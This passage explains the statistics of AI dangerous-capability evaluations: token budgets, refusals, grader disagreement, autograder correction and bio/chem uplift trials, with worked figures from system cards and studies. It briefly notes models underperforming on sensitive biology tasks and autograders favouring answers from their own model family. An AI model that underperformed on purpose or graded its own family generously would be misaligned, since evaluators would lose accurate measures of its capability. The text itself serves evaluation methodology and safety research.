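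The winning prompt's score is too high for the same reason as the best snapshot's. Suppose five prompts are equally good and the evaluator runs each once on 20 items. With the variances above, luck and the interaction would give the five scores a standard deviation of about 6.3 points, and the best of the five would on average be about 7 points too high. A fresh run removes the bias due to luck, but the prompt may still suit those particular items. The evaluator can remove that bias too by choosing the prompt on one set of items and reporting its score on another, though 20 items are few to divide between two sets.

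Even then, the result is an upper bound only for the prompts, tools and harnesses that the evaluator tried. An attacker with more time or a better harness could exceed it.

### Budgets that end the test too soon

A small token budget differs from an unlucky prompt because it almost always lowers the score. An agent that runs out of tokens halfway through a task fails, and will probably fail again if rerun.

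This bias can be large. In AISI's *More compute, more capability*, about 8% of the tasks in a set of short cyber challenges went unsolved until the budget reached at least 10 million tokens, and some needed up to 50 million. No model completed the cyber range The Last Ones with a budget below 30 million. If an evaluator had run the range 300 times with 10 million tokens each and seen 300 failures, the 95% upper bound on the success rate would have been 1%. That bound would have been correct for a 10-million-token budget but badly misleading about the model, because Claude Mythos Preview later finished the range in 3 of 10 attempts with 100 million tokens.

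Longer tasks need more tokens, so a fixed budget cuts off the hardest ones first. AISI also measured the length of the cyber tasks, in human working hours, that a model can complete with an 80% success rate. For the best recent models, this length was roughly 2 hours with a budget of 2.5 million tokens and 14 hours with 50 million. The estimated trend over the past year was about 60% steeper at the larger budget, because newer models made better use of the extra tokens.

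McFadyen and colleagues compared typical published token budgets with much larger ones and found that the effect depends on the test. The larger budgets added about 12 points on both difficult mathematics and expert-level questions, but only 0.3 points on medical conversations and on one set of software bugs. On the cyber challenges, all ten models were still improving when they reached the limit of 50 million tokens.

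AISI therefore recommends reporting a curve of scores against budgets. If the curve is still rising at the largest budget, the final score is a lower bound. A flat curve is more reassuring, but McFadyen and colleagues point out that a time limit or a cap on the number of turns can also flatten it.

*Beyond Success Rate* (2026) recommends computing the curve from one set of completed runs by checking which would have succeeded under each smaller budget. Because every budget uses the same runs, luck can't make a smaller budget look better than a larger one. This works less well if the agent knows its budget, since it might have worked differently with a smaller one.

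### The dispute over the RNA task

A dispute over the Mythos 5.1 system card also concerns budgets. In one of the card's biology tests, a model receives measurements for some RNA sequences, predicts the measurements for others and proposes new sequences that should score well. Anthropic compared its models with 57 people from the US job market for machine learning in biology. The people had two to three hours, while each model had eight attempts, each with two hours of tool use, a graphics processor and one million tokens.

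Mythos 5.1's average score beat the 75th percentile of the human participants on both prediction and design, which was Anthropic's first threshold for notable capability. The second threshold required the average to beat the best human participant. One of the eight runs beat that participant on prediction. Anthropic concluded that the model matches the top performers in that job market on tasks of this length.

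Critics of the card object that a million tokens may be too few. They estimate that the tokens cost about $50 and that the people in the comparison had two to ten times the resources. They also argue that models often improve with larger budgets and that this task still has room for higher scores. This second argument seems more important, since someone trying to build a weapon would not stop spending at $50.

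Anthropic also ran a second condition with two million tokens and 24 hours of tool use, and Mythos 5.1 improved on every measure. But the model also received eight scored reports from earlier attempts by Mythos Preview, so the improvement could have come from the reports, the extra tokens or the extra time. Running the original task at several budgets would settle the dispute. An easier first step would be to publish how many of the eight runs reached a limit. If none did, the critics' objection would be much weaker.

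All eight runs had a budget of one million tokens, so their spread shows how much the score varies at that budget but not what would happen at ten million.

A higher score might not have changed Anthropic's decision. Anthropic uses the test as one input when judging whether a model can replace the rare experts needed to develop a new weapon. It says success on the task is necessary but not sufficient for designing new biological sequences. It decided that Mythos 5.1 fell short of the threshold mainly because expert testers found the model's ideas weak and its judgement poor. The critics agree that the model probably does not cross that threshold.

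### Refusals that look like inability

Refusals can also produce a precise but misleading score. *Capabilities of Claude Fable 5 on Biomedical Challenge Problems* (Okonkwo, Hodgson and colleagues, 2026) tested a model with strong biology safeguards on medical questions. On RareBench, which asks for diagnoses of rare diseases, Fable 5 refused 1,115 of 1,122 cases. Its top diagnosis was correct in 0.36% of all cases (95% interval 0.1% to 0.9%), while three other models scored between 21% and 28%. Fable 5's narrow interval reflects how rarely it answered rather than how well it can diagnose.

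Leaving out the refusals is also a problem because the remaining questions are not a random sample. When the researchers reworded the RareBench prompt, Fable 5 answered 104 of the cases it had refused and got 39% of them right. These 104 cases could be unusually easy, and the researchers warn against treating them as representative.

A safer approach is to calculate the score twice, counting every refusal first as a failure and then as a success. On MedQA, a set of 1,273 medical exam questions, Fable 5 refused 222, so its score ranges from 79.7% to 97.2%. On RareBench the range is 0.4% to 99.7%, so the test measured almost nothing about ability. The true figure for MedQA is probably near the top of its range, because Fable 5 was correct on 96.6% of the questions it answered, and the other three models all correctly answered most of the ones it refused.

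*ABC-Bench* (Liu, Nedungadi and colleagues, 2026), a test of biology agents, is a good example of how to report refusals. It corrects average scores for refusals and marks a result as low-confidence if the model refused at least half the samples, with a stronger warning at 90%. On the most sensitive of its three tasks, Claude Sonnet 4.6, Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 refused every sample. The chart marks these refusals so that readers won't mistake them for scores of zero.

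Evaluators first have to find the refusals. *BioSecBench-Refusal* (2026) reports that refusals varied between providers and between runs, so it classifies each run from the full record of what the agent did. AISI's *Assuring agent safety evaluations by analysing transcripts* describes a review of 6,390 test records that found refusals and faulty tools. Like a refusal, a faulty tool makes the model fail for a reason unrelated to its ability.

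Even the version of Mythos 5.1 without harmlessness safeguards occasionally refused or underperformed on a small fraction of the sensitive biology tasks, although Anthropic believes this did not significantly affect its conclusions. Underperformance is harder to detect than refusal because the record may contain only a poor answer.

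## Disagreement among human and automated graders

Software can mark a multiple-choice answer, but it usually can't determine whether a free-form laboratory plan would work. Evaluators can't test a plan for a weapon by carrying it out, so they rely on the judgement of specialists or of an *autograder*, a language model that scores another model's answers. Graders disagree, so a score on an open-ended test depends partly on the grader.

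### How graders differ

Some graders are stricter and give every answer a lower score. Some are less consistent, and might give the same answer a 2 on Monday and a 3 on Friday. Graders can also read the rubric differently. If a rubric rewards "actionable" information, one chemist may ask whether an expert could act on it, and another whether a beginner could.

Inconsistency averages out over many answers, but severity doesn't, so reducing its effect takes more graders.

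Jin and colleagues asked three specialists in chemical and biological safety to score 50 model responses for harmfulness on a scale from 0 to 100. Two gave average scores of 46 and 44. The third, who scored in steps of five and never used the top of the scale, averaged 36. An evaluator who hired only the third specialist would have reported a lower average than one who hired either of the others.

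The three specialists still had an ICC of 0.85, which means that most of the variance in their scores came from differences between the answers. The ICC can be high even when graders differ in severity, if the answers vary widely.

When the answers are similar, disagreement between graders can be larger than the effect being measured. In *Skill-Augmented AI Agents for Medical Research Analysis* (2026), experts rated work by AI agents with and without added skills. The skills raised the average rating by 0.39 points, but two experts rating the same work differed by 0.67 points on average. The intraclass correlation (ICC), a measure of agreement between graders, was −0.15. A negative value can occur in a small sample when the graders differ more than the answers do.

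### Agreement beyond chance

The simplest measure of agreement is the share of answers on which two graders give the same verdict. It can mislead when nearly every answer fails. Suppose two specialists mark 50 answers:

| | B passes | B fails | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| A passes | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| A fails | 2 | 45 | 47 |
| Total | 3 | 47 | 50 |

They agree on 46 answers, or 92%. But each of them passes only 6% of the answers, so they would agree most of the time even if they handed out their passes at random. The chance of agreement would then be 0.06 × 0.06 + 0.94 × 0.94, or 88.7%. *Cohen's kappa* is the improvement over chance, as a share of the largest improvement possible:

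κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement)/(1 − chance agreement)

The specialists agreed on 92.0% of the answers, and 88.7% agreement was expected by chance, so kappa is (0.920 − 0.887)/(1 − 0.887), or 0.29. Perfect agreement gives a kappa of 1, and agreement no better than chance gives 0. By a common convention, values of 0.41 to 0.60 are "moderate" and values of 0.61 to 0.80 are "substantial". If each specialist had passed half of the answers and they had still agreed on 92%, kappa would have been 0.84.

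The low kappa reflects a serious disagreement: five answers passed with at least one specialist, but only one passed with both. Those five answers are the only evidence that the model can ever produce a working plan. The disagreement doesn't show in the average score, because both specialists report a 6% success rate.

Kappa is very uncertain in a sample like this. If B had also passed one of the two answers that only A passed, kappa would have been 0.54. Evaluators should therefore publish the whole table as well as kappa.

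*Krippendorff's alpha* is more flexible, because it allows any number of graders, missing scores and numerical scales. It is

α = 1 − Dₒ/Dₑ

where Dₒ is the average disagreement between graders on the same answer, and Dₑ is the average disagreement between two scores drawn at random from the whole set. For numerical scores, the disagreement is usually the squared difference.

Suppose one grader gives five answers scores of 2, 3, 4, 5 and 6, and another gives them 5, 6, 7, 8 and 9. Dₒ is 9 and Dₑ is about 9.4, so alpha is about 0.05. Yet the graders rank the answers identically, and subtracting 3 from the second grader's scores would raise alpha to 1. A low alpha can therefore come entirely from a difference in severity.

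Agreement among the same graders can look excellent or mediocre depending on the statistic. In *Asking the Right Questions* (2025), three clinicians reviewed an autograder's work and were in exact agreement 86.9% of the time. Their alpha was 0.61, but Gwet's AC1, which estimates chance agreement differently, was 0.90. For the table above, kappa is 0.29, but AC1 would be 0.91. Evaluators should choose the statistic before they see the grades.

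Graders can disagree even with a detailed rubric. *Assessing the Software Security Comprehension of Large Language Models* (2025) reports kappas of 0.41 and 0.42 for pairs of graders who marked 237 and 365 answers. A senior colleague resolved the differences to produce a single set of grades, but another panel might have settled on different ones.

### Three chemists and a zero

Three chemists rated Claude Mythos 5.1. Two judged it about as good as a knowledgeable specialist, which matches the description of a 3 on Anthropic's rubric, and the third gave it a 0. A 0 means the model offered nothing useful beyond textbooks or a simple web search, and a 4 requires rare insights comparable to those of a world-leading expert.

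If the ratings were 3, 3 and 0, the median is 3 and the mean is 2. A rating of 2 describes a model that saves an expert meaningful time, but none of the experts gave that rating. The standard error of the mean is 1 point, and with three ratings the 95% t-interval runs from −2.3 to 6.3, which is wider than the scale.

The median has a similar problem. Suppose the three experts are a random sample of qualified chemists. Each has about a 50% chance of rating the model above the median rating that all such chemists would give, so there is about a 25% chance that all three ratings fall on the same side of it. The range from 0 to 3 is therefore only a 75% confidence interval for that median. With six experts, the range from lowest to highest would be a 97% interval. Three ratings can show that qualified chemists disagree sharply about the model, but not what a typical chemist would think.

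The 0 is also hard to interpret because each expert rated scenarios they had developed with the model. The third chemist may be a severe grader, may have prompted the model less effectively, or may have chosen a topic on which it is weak. If all three had also rated each other's transcripts, Anthropic could have distinguished severe grading from the other two explanations. That would have taken a few more hours of their time and no new recruits.

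Comparisons between models are stronger evidence when the same expert rates both, because a severe grader is severe on both. The two chemists who gave the higher ratings considered Mythos 5.1 equivalent to Mythos 5. Biology experts who had tested both models rated Mythos 5.1 as equivalent or lower. Contrary to some of those experts, the review *Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1* assumes that Mythos 5.1 is at least as capable as Mythos 5 in dangerous areas.

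Specific faults are also easier to trust than ratings, because another specialist can check them, however harshly the person who found them grades. The testers documented calculations wrong by a factor of ten and figures that turned out to be guesses.

Critics of the system card object that Anthropic's decision about new weapons depends too heavily on a small number of experts, possibly fewer than ten, and want it to recruit more. Anthropic notes that no expert it has tested has given any model a 4. But if nine experts rate a model and none gives it a 4, the share of similar experts who would give it a 4 could still be as high as 28% (the 95% upper bound).

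Anthropic acknowledges some uncertainty in its judgement. It also kept the expanded biology safeguards it had chosen for Mythos 5, which makes a mistake less harmful. *Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1* raises the broader concern that these evaluations have become largely "vibe checks" as models outgrew the formal tests. The review describes this as acceptable from a developer that people trust, but a poor basis for regulation.

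### Correcting an autograder's score

Autograders can mark thousands of answers cheaply, but they can give much higher scores than experts do. Jin and colleagues used GPT-4o-mini, which scored the 50 responses for harmfulness 18 points higher on average than the specialists did. It also scored 24 points too high on 50 dialogues that tested how well models resisted harmful requests. This made models look too dangerous on the first measure, where a high score meant danger, and too safe on the second, where it meant safety. Because the autograder ranked the answers in roughly the same order as the specialists, the researchers use it only to rank models.

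For pass-or-fail grades, the errors are easier to describe. *Sensitivity* is the share of correct answers that the autograder accepts, and *specificity* is the share of wrong answers that it rejects. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, recommend a correction that Rogan and Gladen published in 1978 for medical screening tests:

true rate = (observed rate + specificity − 1)/(sensitivity + specificity − 1)

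Suppose 100 of 300 answers are correct, and an autograder has a sensitivity of 0.90 and a specificity of 0.85. It accepts 90 of the correct answers and 30 of the 200 wrong ones, so the measured success rate is 120/300, or 40%. The correction formula gives (0.40 + 0.85 − 1)/(0.90 + 0.85 − 1), or 0.25/0.75, which is the true rate of 33%.

The correction removes the bias but increases the noise. Dividing by 0.75 makes the standard error a third larger, even if the evaluator knows the error rates exactly. With 100 answers and an observed rate of 40%, the standard error rises from 4.9 percentage points to 6.5.

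In practice, the evaluator has to estimate the error rates from answers that people have also graded. Let a be the sensitivity, estimated from m₁ correct answers, and b the specificity, estimated from m₀ wrong ones. If p is the observed rate on n answers and t is the corrected rate, Lee and colleagues give the variance as

[p(1 − p)/n + (1 − t)² × b(1 − b)/m₀ + t² × a(1 − a)/m₁]/(a + b − 1)²

Suppose specialists have identified 20 correct answers and 20 wrong ones, and the autograder accepts 18 of the correct ones and rejects 17 of the wrong ones. The corrected score then has a standard error of 10.1 points, about twice the raw score's. Its 95% interval, with the adjustment that Lee and colleagues recommend for small samples, runs from 8% to 53%, compared with 30% to 50% for the raw score. Even if the autograder marked a million more answers, the standard error would stay above 7.7 points,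 because the autograder's error rates would be just as uncertain.

Specificity matters most when success is rare. A grader with a specificity of 0.85 would mark 15% of answers as successes even if the model never succeeded. In the example, uncertainty about specificity contributes almost six times as much variance as uncertainty about sensitivity. Lee and colleagues therefore recommend a small pilot to decide how many human-graded answers of each kind to collect.

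For some tests, nobody can measure these error rates. Anthropic warns that automatic scoring in one of its biology tests may reject some valid approaches and accept some designs that wouldn't function. Only a laboratory experiment could show which designs work, and that would be too dangerous. Lee and colleagues treat human grades as correct, so their correction carries over any mistakes the humans make.

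### Combining human and automated grades

*Prediction-powered inference* uses human grades to correct an autograder's average score. People grade a random subset of the answers. The evaluator averages the autograder's scores on all the answers, then adds the average difference on the subset, human score minus automated score. A refined version gives the autograder less weight when its scores track the human grades poorly.

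Arawjo gives a formula for the number of human grades equivalent to such a mixture. If N answers have automated grades, L of them also have human grades, and the correlation between the two sets of grades is ρ, the equivalent number is L/(1 − ρ²(1 − L/N)). In the running example, ρ² is about 0.52, so 40 human grades and 100 automated ones are equivalent to about 58 human grades.

| Grading of the 100 answers | Standard error |
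|---|---|
| Autograder alone, uncorrected (about 7 points too high) | 4.9 points |
| Autograder, corrected with exactly known error rates | 6.5 points |
| Autograder, corrected with rates from 40 other answers | 10.1 points |
| Specialists grade 40, no autograder | 7.5 points |
| Specialists grade 40, combined with the autograder | 6.2 points |
| Specialists grade all 100 | 4.7 points |

The correction based on 40 other answers does worse than ignoring the autograder and having specialists grade 40 of the test answers. For a test this small, it is best to pay specialists to grade every answer. Autograders become useful when there are far more answers than people can read.

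Arawjo mainly warns against treating autograder scores as human scores after a check shows good agreement. In one demonstration, a panel of six autograders scored 860 real student essays on four topics. On 30 essays per topic, the panel had "substantial" agreement with trained human raters (weighted kappa = 0.66). A standard test on the panel's scores found a highly significant difference in quality between topics (p = 0.0002). The human scores for all 860 essays showed no significant difference (p = 0.47), and neither did the corrected analysis (p = 0.31). The panel had overrated essays on one topic and underrated those on another.

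Higher agreement between human and automated graders doesn't necessarily prevent false findings. In Arawjo's simulations with rating scales, the risk of a false finding was highest when agreement was between 0.80 and 0.90. This is probably because when an autograder has little random error, even a small bias is more likely to show up as a real difference in the test. For pass-or-fail grades, a higher kappa did reduce the risk, but in one case false findings still occurred about 37% of the time with a kappa of 0.81. The corrected tests kept the rate near the intended 5% as long as people graded a random sample.

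Arawjo recommends at least 30 human grades for each model or condition, and the evalstats package does not apply the correction with fewer than 15. Its main comparison function requires at least 50 items, which rules out many dangerous-capability tests. The correction also requires human grades that were not used to improve the autograder's prompt, because the autograder would otherwise look more accurate on those answers than on the rest.

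### When graders treat models differently

An autograder's error rates can depend on which model wrote the answers. In *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, Fiedler (2026) compared Gemma 3 and Qwen 2.5 on biology questions from a general-knowledge benchmark. Gemma 3 was actually 4.8 points better, but one autograder was much worse at judging its answers than Qwen 2.5's, and the raw scores put Gemma 3 12.7 points behind. Applying the same correction to both models increased the error, putting Gemma 3 an estimated 33 points behind (95% interval 19 to 49 points behind).

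Separate corrections for each model gave an interval from 64 points behind to 53 points ahead, too wide to show which model was better. Prediction-powered inference identified the better model correctly but estimated its lead at 14.9 points, with an interval that excluded the true value. This autograder was unusually poor. For Gemma 3, its sensitivity and specificity summed to barely more than 1. Fiedler recommends checking that sum for every model before relying on any correction.

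AISI researchers have developed a way to look for such problems during the evaluation itself. Dubois, Coppock and colleagues (2025), in *Skewed Score*, describe each score with an equation that adds up separate effects:

score = baseline + grader + model + item + interactions

The analysis adds the effects together on a hidden continuous scale, then uses estimated cut-off points to convert the sum into a grade from 1 to 10. The grader effect measures how severely each grader marks. An interaction between grader and model can show that an autograder favours answers from its own model family, and an interaction between grader and item can show that graders read the rubric differently. The analysis is Bayesian, so each effect has a credible interval, and partial pooling means each grader's estimate also draws on data from other graders of the same type.

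In one simulated example, a person and an autograder each scored 100 answers, and the method showed that the autograder was stricter. Another simulated example included a second autograder from a different model family. Each autograder seemed to favour its own family, but the intervals overlapped, so the result was inconclusive.

In a larger example, each of two models answered each of four questions 25 times. Krippendorff's alpha was below zero, which looked like severe disagreement. Removing each grader's average severity raised alpha substantially. The graders had mostly disagreed about how generous to be, and an evaluator can adjust for differences in generosity much more easily than for random grading.

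The researchers chose the biases in these examples, so the examples show how the method works but not how biased real autograders are. The AI Security Institute's *LLM judges on trial* recommends checking an autograder on the specific task it will grade. In their reporting standard, McCaslin and colleagues ask developers to say whether they compared an autograder with human graders.

### A new autograder can create a false trend

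Developers replace autograders as better models become available, which can make capabilities appear to change when they haven't. Suppose an old autograder has a sensitivity of 0.90 and a specificity of 0.85, and its replacement has the same sensitivity but a specificity of 0.95. A model that truly succeeds on 5% of tasks would score 19% with the old autograder and 9% with the new one. If developers grade this model with the old autograder and an equally capable successor with the new one, the successor's score will be about half as high.

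Evaluators can fix this by keeping every model's answers and regrading them all with the new autograder. In this example, both generations would then score about 9%, and the apparent decline would disappear. Regrading usually costs far less than running the old models again, and it still works if a developer has withdrawn them. Evaluators can also run the new autograder on answers that people have already graded, to measure its sensitivity and specificity without new human grading.

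Regrading cannot fix a grader bias that affects one model generation more than another. *Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1* notes that Mythos 5.1 gives better grades to Claude models, and autograders often prefer longer answers. If a new model writes longer answers than its predecessor, an autograder might give it higher scores for length, which could be mistaken for a gain in capability. Specialists can check for this by grading a random sample of answers from both generations without knowing which model wrote them.

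Human panels need the same precaution. If a developer recruits new chemists for each model, a change in the ratings may come from the change of chemists rather than the change of model. Having the new panel also grade some of the previous model's transcripts, without knowing which model produced them, would show how much of the change came from the new graders.

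## Uplift trials with few participants

Uplift trials address misuse more directly than expert ratings do, because they measure how people perform with a model's help rather than how good that help looks to a specialist.

### Arms, controls and people

In a standard uplift trial, researchers recruit people with similar backgrounds and randomly assign each person to a group, called an *arm*. People in the treatment arm get the model and the internet, while those in the control arm get only the internet. Everyone attempts the same task with the same time limit, and graders score the results without knowing who had the model. The estimated uplift is the difference between the two arms' average scores.

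Random assignment can still leave one arm more skilled than the other, but any imbalance is due to chance, so a confidence interval can account for it. A trial without a control arm can't measure uplift. For example, in one exercise on catastrophic scenarios, Anthropic gave Mythos Preview to all ten biologists. Graders found no plan that was both heavily assisted by the model and likely to succeed, but there was no way to tell how the biologists would have done without it.

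Each participant usually produces one result, which reflects their skill and effort as well as the model's run-to-run noise and the grader's severity. Scores can vary widely even among people using the same model. In a trial in the *Beam Model Technical Report*, the company Reflection gave ten people without science degrees five hours with the model Kimi K3 to plan the laboratory reconstruction of a dangerous virus. Eight scored zero, one scored about 10 and one scored 56.

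Recruiting more participants is the only way to average out differences between them. If each arm has n participants and their results have a standard deviation of σ, the standard error of the difference between the arms' means is σ√(2/n).

Some trials reduce this error by having each person do some tasks with the model and others without it. Much of the difference in skill between people then cancels out. If ρ is the correlation between a person's results in the two conditions, the variance of the average difference is 2σ²(1 − ρ)/n. When ρ is 0.7, ten people give as precise an estimate as 67 people split between two arms. But people learn as they go, so researchers need several comparable tasks and a balanced order.

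### The virology protocol trials

For its Mythos Preview system card, Anthropic gave biologists with PhD-level training but no weapons experience 16 hours to write a complete protocol for recovering a virus from synthetic DNA. The 96-point grading rubric included 18 possible *critical failures*, any one of which would make the procedure fail.

The control group had six people with internet access only. The card also includes five runs in which Mythos Preview worked as an agent without a human partner, and results from an earlier Opus 4.5 trial with its own control group of 11.

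| Group | Size | Days allowed | Average critical failures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.5 (earlier trial) | 10 people | 4 | 5.6 |
| Opus 4.6 | 10 people | 3 | 6.6 |
| Mythos Preview | 12 people | 3 | 4.3 |
| Mythos Preview alone | 5 runs | – | 4.0 |

Nobody produced a complete protocol, and every average was far above the 1.8 failures that Anthropic would have considered notable. The agent did about as well as the people who used the same model, so the trial provides no evidence that the biologists improved on what the model could do alone.

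Opus 4.6 appears less helpful than Opus 4.5 in the table, but the Opus 4.5 group could spread its 16 hours over four days instead of three. Anthropic warns that such differences may have affected the results. A longer deadline probably helps. In Anthropic's card for Opus 4.5, the control group had four days and scored higher than the control group in the Opus 4 trial, which had two. That card also gives the Opus 4.5 average as 5.8 failures rather than 5.6. The difference is only two failures across ten protocols, but it is a fifth of the apparent decline from Opus 4.5 to Opus 4.6.

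Anthropic describes the Mythos Preview protocols as significantly better than those of the internet-only group. It says only that they were better "on average" than the Opus 4.6 protocols, and it doesn't say whether Opus 4.6 differed significantly from Opus 4.5. Its discussion gives no standard deviations, intervals or p-values, so readers can't check the strength of any of these comparisons.

Some of the published details limit what the standard deviation could be. The Mythos Preview group averaged 4.3 critical failures, its best protocol had two, and at most two people had fewer than four. If each count is a whole number, the standard deviation must be between about 0.9 and 2.5. The Opus 4.6 group averaged 6.6 and its best protocol also had two, so its standard deviation must be at least 1.6. A value of 2 is therefore a reasonable guess for both groups.

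### What ten people per arm can show

With a standard deviation of 2 failures and ten people per arm, the standard error of the difference is 2 × √(2/10), or 0.89 failures. For samples this small, the 95% interval is the difference plus or minus 2.1 standard errors, or about 1.9 failures. The apparent decline from Opus 4.5 to Opus 4.6 was one failure, so its interval runs from an improvement of 0.9 to a decline of 2.9. Even if both groups had had the same deadline, the trial couldn't have shown which model was more helpful.

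A trial needs about 16σ²/d² people in each arm to have an 80% chance of detecting a true difference of d at the usual 5% significance level, where σ is the standard deviation. The table shows how much the required number of people depends on σ.

| Standard deviation | 95% interval with 10 per arm | Difference that 10 per arm would detect 80% of the time | People per arm needed to detect one failure |
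|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | ±1.4 | 2.0 | 36 |
| 2 | ±1.9 | 2.6 | 64 |
| 3 | ±2.8 | 4.0 | 144 |

Two arms of 64 biologists each, at 16 hours per person, would need about 2,000 hours of specialist time. That is a lot for one comparison, but these trials directly inform decisions about models that cost far more to train.

The gap between Mythos Preview and Opus 4.6 was larger, at 2.3 failures. Its interval would run from 0.5 to 4.1 if the standard deviation were 2, but would include zero if the standard deviation were above about 2.6. Anthropic may therefore have found a significant difference and not mentioned it, found none, or not run the test.

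A significance test would also assume that participants were randomly assigned to models, but the card does not state how Anthropic assigned them. The Opus 4.6 card lists its own virology protocol trial, so the Opus 4.6 group may have come from that earlier trial. If it did, differences in recruitment could explain part of the gap, and the interval wouldn't account for them.

The control group of six also limits precision. With 12 people in the other arm and a standard deviation of 2, a difference must exceed 2.1 failures to be significant. The uplift over the internet alone was therefore probably large, but its confidence interval would be more than four failures wide. Adding six people to the control group, which is also the baseline for every model in the trial, would have narrowed the interval by about a fifth.

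### Why a ratio is less stable

Developers often express uplift as a ratio, such as "twice the score of the control group". In the Opus 4.5 trial, people with the model scored 0.668 on average, and Anthropic reports an uplift of 1.97 times. The company had registered in advance that a ratio above 2 would be an important signal.

These figures imply that the control group averaged about 0.34. If one of its 11 members had scored 0.06 lower, the ratio would have reached 2.

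A ratio includes the errors of both averages. For large enough samples, its relative standard error is approximately

√((standard error of treatment/treatment average)² + (standard error of control/control average)²)

Suppose individual scores had a standard deviation of 0.15 in both arms. The control group would then contribute about three and a half times as much variance to the ratio as the treatment group, mainly because its average score is about half as large. The 95% interval for the ratio would run from about 1.5 to 2.6, so a result of 1.97 wouldn't show whether the true uplift is above or below 2.

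Ratios can also hide improvements. Between the Opus 4 and Opus 4.5 trials, the ratio of the treatment average to the control average rose about 8%, from 1.82 to 1.97, while the difference between the averages rose by nearly half, from about 0.22 to 0.33. The ratio rose less because the control group scored higher in the later trial. Anthropic was right to compare each model with its own control group, but readers need both averages and an interval for the difference to judge the change.

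The problem is worst when the ratio's denominator is close to zero. The *Beam Model Technical Report* compared two models, with ten novices using each. The Kimi K3 group averaged 6.6 points and the Beam group 0.4, which makes Kimi K3 look more than 16 times as helpful. Without one participant who scored 56, the Kimi K3 average falls to 1.1 and the ratio to about 3. Only one person in the Beam group scored above zero, and if that person had also scored zero, the ratio would be undefined.

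### OpenAI's trial and the significance threshold

In 2024, OpenAI ran a trial with 50 experts and 50 students, which was large for the time. Participants had either the internet alone or the internet and GPT-4. *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (Gupta, Mohanty and colleagues, 2026) summarizes the result as at most mild uplift, which was not significant after correction for multiple comparisons.

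The dispute is about the *Bonferroni correction*, which OpenAI used. If researchers test ten independent outcomes and the model has no effect, there is about a 40% chance that at least one will look significant at the 5% level. The correction keeps that chance below 5% by dividing the threshold by the number of tests. With ten tests, a result needs a p-value below 0.005 instead of 0.05.

The correction makes a trial more likely to miss a real effect. Suppose 25 experts had the model and 25 did not. The trial would have an 80% chance of detecting a difference of 0.8 standard deviations at the usual threshold of 0.05, but only about a 50% chance at a threshold of 0.005. The correction is also stricter than necessary when the outcomes are related, as the accuracy and completeness of one plan usually are.

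A false alarm might lead a developer to add safeguards it didn't need, while a missed effect might lead it to release a dangerous model without safeguards. The strict threshold makes missed effects more likely, so it is a questionable default for a safety test. A better solution is to choose one primary outcome in advance and publish intervals for the rest. Dropping the correction and reporting whichever outcome looks worst would be misleading.

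Trials of this size remained uncommon. Gupta and colleagues also list a RAND study with 15 teams, which found no significant difference in the quality of attack plans (p = 0.64), and a laboratory pilot with five people per arm. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Human uplift trials* (July 2025) listed one trial by Anthropic, with 8 to 10 people per group, and none by six other developers. The list apparently didn't include OpenAI's 2024 study.

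### Larger trials in 2026

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) tested whether novices could do laboratory work, whereas most uplift trials end with a written plan. The researchers randomly assigned 153 people with little laboratory experience to use either the internet alone (76) or the internet and leading language models (77). Over eight weeks, participants had up to 39 four-hour sessions to attempt laboratory tasks that model the steps of producing a virus. Staff assessed samples without knowing which group they came from.

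The primary outcome, fixed in advance, was completing three core tasks. Four people with the models completed all three (5.2%), as did five people without them (6.6%). The ratio of these rates is 0.79, with a 95% interval from 0.24 to 2.62. The models could therefore have cut the completion rate by about three quarters, multiplied it by about two and a half, or had an effect anywhere in between.

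Other results leaned towards uplift. In the cell culture task, 68.8% succeeded with the models and 55.3% without them, a ratio of 1.25 with an interval of roughly 0.97 to 1.6. For 21 of the 22 steps that the researchers tracked, more people reached the step with the models than without them. In a hierarchical statistical model that combined the tasks, access to the models multiplied success on a typical task by an estimated 1.42, with a 95% credible interval from 0.74 to 2.62. But Hong and colleagues chose this analysis after the trial, because so few people had completed the tasks.

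Among people who attended at least 35 sessions, those with access to the models also did significantly better in cell culture (79.7% compared with 62.5%). This evidence is weaker than it looks because random assignment balanced the groups only at the start of the trial, and the models may have affected who dropped out.

A computer-based trial found a much larger effect. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026) tested 57 novices on eight sets of biology problems and reported that those with models were 4.16 times as accurate (95% interval 2.63 to 6.87). That figure is an odds ratio, and accuracy rose from about 5% to just over 17%, which is closer to 3.5 times. The effect is still large, and the interval is well above 1.

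Of the 57 people, ten without science backgrounds answered the six sets of shorter questions, alternating between working with and without the models. The other 47, who had science and programming backgrounds, did the longer tasks, usually one each, in separate arms. Each person's answers to the shorter questions form a cluster, as questions that share a source do, so these ten clusters give little information about how uplift varies across the population.

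The only set without a gain was a long virology task, on which people scored 0.53 with the models and 0.58 without them. The researchers had given every participant the key scientific paper for that task, which may have removed much of the models' advantage. They had also accidentally left out part of the instructions.

Zhang and colleagues measured answers given on a computer, while Hong and colleagues measured laboratory work. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026), a review, warns against directly comparing uplift estimates from such different studies. The two findings could both be correct, because a novice can get an answer from a model that they couldn't have found alone and still fail to keep cells alive.

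The largest trial covered chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear scenarios. Gupta and colleagues, most of whom worked at Amazon, tested an unreleased model with 527 non-expert participants, about 120 to 140 per domain. In each domain, one group planned with the model, another planned without it, and a third planned without it on the first day and revised the plan with it on the second. Experts scored each plan four to six times without knowing whether the model had been used.

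The researchers counted uplift as material only if a measure improved significantly after a Bonferroni correction and by at least 10% of its scale. Both the new plans and the revised plans had to pass. Only the radiological domain met the standard.

This rule protects well against false alarms, but it can miss uplift that the researchers themselves would call material. The biology comparison had 49 new plans written with the model and 90 written without it. If scores on a 100-point scale have a standard deviation of 20 and there are 20 measures to correct for, a true uplift of 10 points on one measure would be significant only about 42% of the time, and the revised plans would also have to pass.

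The comparison of revised plans has the opposite problem. People in that group had four extra hours to improve their work, and no group revised its plans without the model. Any improvement could therefore have come partly from the extra time.

Amazon added safeguards after the radiological result, and a retest found that the model no longer exceeded the thresholds. The safeguards may well have worked, but Gupta and colleagues describe the original result as only slightly above the threshold, and such a result would often fall below it in a second trial even if the model hadn't changed.

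### "No significant uplift" and "no uplift"

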